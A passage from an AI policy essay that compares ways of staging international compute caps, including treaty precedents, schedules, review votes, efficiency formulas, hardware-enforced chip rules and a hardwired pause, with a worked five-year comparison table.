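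Weapon designers can't predict the force of an explosion exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Either side could ask for consultations about these breaches. A compute agreement might need a similar allowance for disputes over how to count operations. It would have less need to excuse accidents, since a training run, unlike an explosion, can be stopped at the limit.

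The treaty did not take legal effect for another sixteen years. The US government held it back until the two countries had completed a companion treaty on explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and then sent both to the Senate in July 1976. Neither country ratified them for many years, but each announced in 1976 that it would respect the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit and insisted on better verification before it would ratify. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to first negotiate verification measures that would allow both treaties to take effect, then seek lower intermediate limits on testing, and eventually end tests altogether as part of a wider process of disarmament. They set no dates for the later steps.

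Talks began that November. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification. The governments agreed on new protocols in June 1990, and both treaties took effect on 11 December.

The new terms were much more intrusive. The other side could measure the shock wave close to the explosion for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and it could send inspectors to tests planned above 35 kilotons. These figures, about a third and a quarter of the strict threshold, worked like monitored thresholds because they brought inspectors to lawful tests fairly near the limit. MIRI's monitored threshold is a hundredth of its strict one, which would bring far more lawful activity under inspection.

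Making ratification depend on verification clearly delayed it, and also gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept inspections it had refused for decades. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also more open to inspection than its predecessors, and US-Soviet relations were improving quickly. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing, and demanding better verification was a respectable way to avoid new limits. The record doesn't show how much of the delay came from real doubt about the instruments.

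The wait did less harm than it might have, because both countries had promised in 1976 to observe the limit. They separated the cap from the legal and technical work needed to confirm it. Negotiators who plan to delay a compute cap until inspection tools improve could do the same, if each side could tolerate some uncertainty about the other's compliance. That would be harder if a single violation could be decisive.

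The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the intermediate limits on nuclear testing promised in 1987. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, as the Cold War ended and political support for testing collapsed. In 1996 governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but according to NTI it has still not taken effect. The two countries completed the first step of the agreed sequence, but events overtook the later ones. This history is useful evidence that rivals can build a verification system together, but weak evidence that completing one step will lead to the next.

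### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A limit of 150 kilotons allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974. A compute cap left unchanged for sixteen years would allow about 67 times as much efficiency-adjusted compute at the end as at the start, even if a research ban had cut the yearly efficiency gain to a factor of 1.3. At a factor of 3, it would allow 43 million times as much. Such growth is unlikely to last sixteen years, but the comparison shows why the testing treaty could survive a long wait without a revised limit.

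A kiloton did not keep exactly the same military value, however. As missiles became more accurate, a smaller warhead could destroy the same target. A standard approximation for attacks on hardened targets makes a warhead's effect proportional to

Y^(2/3) / D²,

where Y is its explosive yield and D is the typical distance by which it misses. Halving the miss distance has the same effect as making the warhead eight times more powerful. The test limit therefore lost some of its hold on what weapons could do, much as a FLOP cap would. But missile engineers needed decades for improvements like this, and each side could watch the other's missile tests. An improvement in training methods can spread through a company in weeks without any visible sign.

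The ozone treaty has a closer equivalent to efficiency-adjusted compute. Parties multiply the tonnes of each chemical by a number for the damage a tonne does, and they can correct these numbers through the adjustment procedure. A tonne of a given CFC does roughly the same damage every year, so a correction mainly reflects better science. But the capability a FLOP provides keeps changing, so parties could adopt the same procedure for compute and still have no reliable number to use.

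It is also easier to verify that a weapon has been destroyed than that an AI model has been deleted. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2023). A destroyed shell can't be used again, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and watching a company delete one copy doesn't show that it has no others.

The count of chemical weapons also has limits, because it covers only what countries declared or later found. Koplow cites a 1993 US Army survey suggesting that as many as 215 sites in 33 states might contain buried chemical weapons. AI chips resemble chemical shells more closely than AI models do. Inspectors can count and destroy chips, and chips that went missing before an agreement present much the same problem as forgotten shells. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for a timetable that registers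 or retires chips than for one that lowers the permitted size of a training run.

Cheating also leaves different traces. Distant instruments can record the shaking from an underground explosion, and illegal CFCs escape into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, although production should have ended by 2010. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A forbidden training run releases nothing comparable, so other countries would have to find the chips or the building.

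The use of a large data centre may be hard to judge even when everyone can see the building. The article in War on the Rocks draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological laboratories. A silo is fixed and visible and has one purpose, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The article places AI computing between the two because a large cluster is easy to see but may run lawful research, commercial services and military programmes on the same chips.

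The article's deeper doubt is whether governments would have a motive for restraint. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could defend itself against the other's weapons. A government that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly might see no comparable reason to hold back. The treaties that survived missed deadlines and measurement errors could tolerate them more easily because less was at stake. The United States gained almost nothing from keeping old mustard gas for another decade, and a nuclear test of 160 kilotons instead of 150 would not have changed the outcome of the Cold War.

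The danger addressed by the Iran deal is closer to the danger in AI, since a government that secretly built a bomb could change the balance of power before others responded. The deal is also the nearest precedent for a rising cap, because it is the only one of these agreements whose main limits were meant to loosen over time. But it restricted one country's programme in return for sanctions relief from others, whereas the United States and China would each limit themselves. Its history is a reason not to assume that a loosening date will settle an argument between governments, but it can't show how two nearly equal rivals would treat a date that applied to both.

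## Designs that combine a schedule with review

The Montreal Protocol's deeper cut applied automatically unless a large majority voted against it, and the Iran deal tied one step to a date or a finding by inspectors, whichever came first. Negotiators could also combine fixed dates with decisions in a compute agreement, but they would have to word the rules carefully, because rules that sound alike can leave the cap at very different levels when a vote fails or an inspection tool is late.

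### Stoppable schedules and gated earliest dates

Under a stoppable schedule, each change happens on its date unless a vote prevents it. For example, an agreement might lower the strict threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2030 unless the United States and China both vote by October 2029 to postpone the cut for a year. Dalrymple's proposal works in much the same way, except that the cap rises daily and an expert board could reverse the increases.

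The most important choice is whether one country can stop a scheduled change alone or both must agree to stop it. If one country can, every change in effect needs the consent of both, and the schedule becomes a series of reviews on fixed dates. If both must agree, a change that worries only one of them goes ahead. The stop also needs a time limit, or a temporary objection could freeze the cap permanently.

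Drafters must also say how the schedule resumes after a stop. Suppose the cap is due to fall tenfold every year and the parties postpone one cut. They could push every later cut back by a year, or make up the missed cut at the next date by lowering the cap a hundredfold at once.

Under a gated earliest date, a change takes effect only once a set date has passed and a condition has been met. For example, the cap might fall to 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2030 or thirty days after inspectors certify that they can check the new limit, whichever is later. If the cap is rising, the condition might be a safety finding about existing models. A company would then know that it won't need chips for larger runs before 2030, but not when it will need them.

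Both designs can delay a scheduled change but cannot bring it forward. This is reassuring when the cap is due to rise, because it cannot rise early. But if the cap is due to fall in 2030 and a discovery in 2028 makes small training runs dangerous, the parties would have to wait until 2030 to lower it unless the agreement also included an emergency power.

### Thresholds tied to measured efficiency

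A formula could replace the negotiators' forecast of algorithmic progress with a measurement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU's AI Act provides for updates to its threshold but contains no automatic formula. A simple one for a strict threshold would be

T(n) = T(0) / G(n),

where T(n) is the cap after n years and G(n) is the measured gain in efficiency since the agreement began. If inspectors found a threefold gain after one year and a twelvefold gain after two, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 and then to 8.3 × 10^23.

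Measuring each year's efficiency gain separately and dividing last year's cap by it would be easier, but the errors would multiply. If efficiency triples every year and measurers always record a 2.4-fold gain, which is 20 per cent too low, the cap would be about three times too loose after five years. If they instead measured the total gain over the five years and their estimate was 20 per cent too low, the cap would be only 1.25 times too loose.

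Measuring the total gain requires a test that still works years later, and benchmarks rarely last that long. The measurers could instead keep one model from the base year as a target. Every year they would use current methods to train a new model that matches it, without using the old model's outputs, and record how much compute they needed. This would need less compute as methods improved, but it would measure the catch-up rate rather than the frontier rate.

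The formula also needs a lower bound, or it could push the cap below what inspectors can check. If F(n) is the lowest cap they can verify in year n, the rule becomes

T(n) = the larger of T(0) / G(n) and F(n).

Even an accurate formula looks backwards. If the cap changes once a year, a breakthrough in February loosens it until the following January.

### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A threshold could also change with the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a "frontier-connected" threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. A regulator might recalculate this threshold at the start of each quarter and apply it for the next three months.

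Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed different thresholds. They first projected the total computing power used for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their central case. They assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

By the end of 2028 they expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The yearly increases in their median totals imply that about 22 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. The relative threshold would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year throughout the period, although the number could be from 6 to 35.

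Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90 per cent intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. Their database also includes only notable models, so it probably misses many smaller ones.

A steady count of models above the threshold would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, and a relative threshold can serve as a filter for closer examination, which is the role Pistillo and colleagues give thresholds. A relative threshold makes much less sense as a ban. If states forbid any run larger than the largest existing model, the threshold is a fixed number. If they allow runs up to twice as large, the cap doubles whenever a developer reaches it, so developers would control how fast it rises. Three such runs would raise it eightfold.

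The relative threshold also ignores absolute danger. If the largest model grew tenfold, a model that needed examination the year before could become exempt even though it was no safer. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from being close to the frontier.

### Monitoring before prohibition

An agreement can also combine dates and evidence by requiring developers to report a type of training run before banning it. In the example of a cap that falls to 10^25 FLOP in 2030, the agreement could require developers to declare every run above that size and admit inspectors from the start of 2029. The inspectors would get a year of practice on lawful runs. The ban could also depend on their results, for example by taking effect only if they had confirmed the size of 95 per cent of the declared runs.

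The year's notice would encourage companies to finish runs that were about to become illegal, and companies would have to show inspectors their methods earlier. A country planning to cheat could use the year to learn what inspectors look for. But the parties would find out whether their inspection methods worked before anyone had to rely on them to catch a violation.

If a cap is going to rise, monitoring has to start well before the increase so that inspectors can register the extra chips as they arrive. After the cap rises, newly lawful runs can stay under close monitoring until the next review.

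AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that this stage could begin without new technology. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies and could read the companies' internal messages and work records. The inspectors would probably notice a forbidden run at a known company, but they would learn little about a secret site.

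### Chips with rules that governments can update

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), an idea Dalrymple originally developed, would build part of an agreement into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can sign a statement that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and may destroy the AI chip.

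The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that reaches the cap. This suits an agreement that begins with monitoring, because the same devices could report large runs in the first year and, after a software update, block them in the second.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes who would control those updates. In its basic design, all of a small group of major states must sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after a period such as three months, and a device that has received no new rules by then stops working. If the group can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of states, perhaps a majority, can extend the old ones.

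The rules could include a schedule of future caps, since the devices contain a clock. The schedule would still need renewal every few months, so governments could not rely on it for ten years unless they gave up the frequent updates that let them fix mistakes.

The extension rule determines what happens in a deadlock. If nobody can extend the old rules, any state can shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. If one state can extend them alone, it can join the others in signing a stricter limit and then secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. Requiring a majority helps in large groups, but in a group of three, two members could still coerce the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest having the signing devices number every signature so that no state could approve two conflicting sets of rules, but they leave the details to later research.

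They consider two other arrangements that would be useful for staging. When a device's rules expire, it could fall back on a basic set that still permits small computations, which would make deadlock less disruptive. This is technically difficult and might have to wait for later versions. Alternatively, rules could become looser but never stricter. That would suit a cap that starts very low after a serious AI accident and rises as evidence of safety accumulates. But users could ignore updates that gave them nothing, so governments couldn't force them to fix a security flaw. Better algorithms might also make runs below the original limit dangerous, and the limit couldn't be lowered in response.

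Automatic enforcement may not make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie compare a state's payoff from cooperating, which they set at 1, with its payoff from cheating and restarting the race. Cooperation is stable if

U × (1 − P) × W < 1,

where U is the value of winning the race, P is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and W is the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. With U at 1.5 and P at 10 per cent, cheating pays only if W is above 74 per cent. With U at 2, it pays above 56 per cent.

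If chips only report violations, the other side can stop complying as soon as it sees one. If chips enforce the cap, a state that gets around it may race ahead while its rival's chips are still limited, which raises W. But enforcement also makes it harder for everyone to abandon the limits at once. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. Their model treats losing the race as being as bad as catastrophe, and they accept that this understates the temptation to cheat, since most governments would prefer defeat to extinction.

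Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these chips is possible, but early versions might be less secure and support only simple rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip. Such meters may take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, so an agreement signed soon could not rely on them for its first steps.

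### The hardwired pause

FlexHEGs would keep the limit adjustable, while a "hardwired pause" would deliberately make it hard to change. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models. The factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training needs. Owners would retire their older chips as the new ones became available.

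Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast AI training becomes more efficient. Mint published their column, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, in English. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, suggests a pause of perhaps ten years and says the full period assumes that both the United States and China take part.

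A rough calculation shows why efficiency matters so much. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, the number of chips that could match Astra in the same time after t years is

N = 100,000 / g^t.

If g is 1.3, about 7,300 chips would be enough after ten years. If g is 3, fewer than 10,000 would be enough after just over two years, and two would be enough after ten. The formula is probably unreliable that far ahead, but a ten-year pause seems to require much slower progress than in recent years. The pause itself would help slow progress, because researchers could no longer test new methods in large runs.

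The number of old chips that inspectors could safely miss would shrink at the same rate. At the start, they could miss 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the world's total. After ten years at g = 1.3, the parties would need to have accounted for all but one in 2,800. Eichengreen and colleagues list a thorough census of existing chips among the conditions for success.

The steps in this plan change factories and hardware stocks, so they are slower and harder to reverse than changes to a number in a treaty. This partly answers Forethought's objection that chips might pile up under an agreement that then collapses. A country that left would have plenty of hardware for running models but little for training them, and would first have to restart production of training hardware.

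The pause would be just as hard to end early if the danger turned out to be small. The researchers suggest keeping some training-capable chips in internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for declared research. They also warn that today's leading AI companies could become protected monopolists. Some progress would continue during the pause, since the world's many inference-only chips would provide plenty of computing power for the methods in *Beyond Training* that improve a finished model's answers.

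Phasing out old chips would need its own rule. A fixed date could leave hospitals and businesses without AI services they depend on if new chips were produced slowly. If owners had to retire old chips only when replacements arrived, they could delay by ordering few replacements. Setting an earliest retirement date and requiring a minimum order of replacements might prevent both problems.

### Four designs over five years

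The following exercise is illustrative. Its figures show how the rules respond to trouble and don't predict what an agreement would achieve. It makes these assumptions:

- The cap starts at 10^27 FLOP, and the parties want to keep the permitted capability close to its original level. They expect efficiency to triple each year, so they plan to divide the cap by three after one, two, three and four years.
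- Inspectors can check any cap of 10^26 FLOP or more from the start. Lower caps need new tools, due after three years, when the planned cap first falls below 10^26. Once ready, the tools can check any lower cap.
- The deciding council consists of the United States and China, and every decision needs both. Except in the deadlock case, they measure efficiency correctly and act on each anniversary.
- Under the pure schedule, nobody can change the planned cuts. Under pure review, the council can choose any cap that inspectors can check, and the old cap stays if it doesn't agree.
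- Under the stoppable schedule, the council can postpone a cut but can't deepen it, and it postpones any cut that inspectors can't check.
- Under gated earliest dates, each planned cut also needs a finding that inspectors can check the new cap, and both countries must accept the finding.
- Each case changes only one thing. Either efficiency grows sixfold a year, or the new tools arrive after five years, or the two countries agree on nothing from the first day.

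The multiples in the table compare the efficiency-adjusted compute the cap permits at the end of the fifth year with the amount it permitted on the first day. If everything goes to plan, the multiple is 3 for all four designs, because a year has passed since the last cut.

| Design | Efficiency grows faster | Tools arrive two years late | Council deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure schedule | 96 times; the cuts are too small | 3 times, but nobody can check the cap for two years | 3 times; the cuts continue |
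| Pure review | 6 times; the council makes larger cuts | 24 times; the cap waits at 10^26 FLOP | 243 times; the cap never falls |
| Stoppable schedule | 96 times; a vote can't deepen the cuts | 27 times; the council postpones two cuts | 3 times; nobody can stop the cuts |
| Gated earliest dates | 96 times; the dates can't move forward | 27 times; two cuts fail the test | 243 times; no finding wins acceptance |

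When efficiency grows faster than expected, only pure review keeps up. Even under pure review, the council has to keep the cap at 10^26 FLOP until the inspection tools are ready, and just before the third anniversary the cap permits about 22 times the original amount. The exercise also favors pure review by assuming that the council measures efficiency perfectly and acts without delay.

Every design has problems if verification tools arrive late. Under the pure schedule, which looks best in theory, a country that complies can't tell for two years whether its rival is complying too. The other designs keep the cap at a level inspectors can check, but that level allows much more capable models. For declared chips, the parties could fall back on the power cuts that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, but hidden chips would remain a problem.

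The deadlock results depend on who can stop a cut and who can issue findings. If either country could stop a cut alone and did so every year, the stoppable schedule would also reach 243 times. If inspectors could issue findings without the council's approval, gated earliest dates would stay at 3. If the tools were late and the council deadlocked at once, the stoppable schedule would do no better than the pure schedule, because nobody could postpone the cuts that inspectors couldn't check.

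In a deadlock, a stoppable schedule is stricter than gated earliest dates if the cap is due to fall, but more permissive if the cap is due to rise. Suppose the cap is due to double on each of the four anniversaries while efficiency triples every year. A stoppable schedule would keep raising the cap through a deadlock and permit 3,888 times the original effective compute at the end of year five. Gated earliest dates would hold the cap still and permit 243 times the original.

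The efficiency formula with a lower bound does at least as well as pure review in every column (6, 24 and 3 times) if technical staff can apply it without a vote. But the two governments would then be handing control of the cap to the people who measure efficiency and certify the inspection tools, and neither is likely to do that without a say in who those people are and how they work.

### Objections to mixed rules

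Mixed rules are harder to understand and plan around. In the exercise, the cap after the fourth anniversary ranges from 7.7 × 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, depending on the design and the case. Legislators asked to approve the agreement would not know what it would permit in year five, and companies would not know how many chips to buy. The drafters might also fail to foresee how a vote, a date and a lower bound would interact.

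Putting the rules into hardware doesn't remove this difficulty. Aarne and Petrie would like to forbid future rules that favour one state over another, but they say this principle is hard to express precisely enough for a device to apply. Unlike a FLOP limit, which is easy to program, a condition such as "safe enough" has the same problem.

Conditions also create disputes. If each of four steps has a 20 per cent chance of a serious argument over whether its condition has been met, and the arguments are independent, the chance of at least one is 59 per cent. The parties could name an arbitrator in advance and give it thirty days to decide, but a government that lost an important ruling might ignore it. Narrow conditions help, because it is easier to settle whether inspectors found 59 out of 59 staged violations than whether they have adequate tools.

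A government that disliked a cut could also prevent the cut's condition from being met by spending too little on the inspection tools or refusing to test them at its sites. The agreement could discourage delay by requiring both sides to switch off a growing share of their chips until the tools were ready, but that would also punish a country that had done its work.

Formulas can be cheated in a different way. A company that learned to train models with a third of the compute could hide the method from the measurers, which would leave the cap three times looser than intended for anyone who knew the method. A country that was behind might instead exaggerate efficiency gains. Measurers could work inside several companies and compare their results, but each developer would still know more about its own methods than the measurers did.

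A relative threshold is even easier to manipulate. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of it would start at 5 × 10^25. One company could raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 with a single run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, even if the resulting model was useless, and free most of its own and its competitors' models from scrutiny. The run would be expensive, but several companies that wanted to avoid inspections could share the cost. Regulators could ignore runs that produced no useful model, but they would then have to test models' capabilities, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid.
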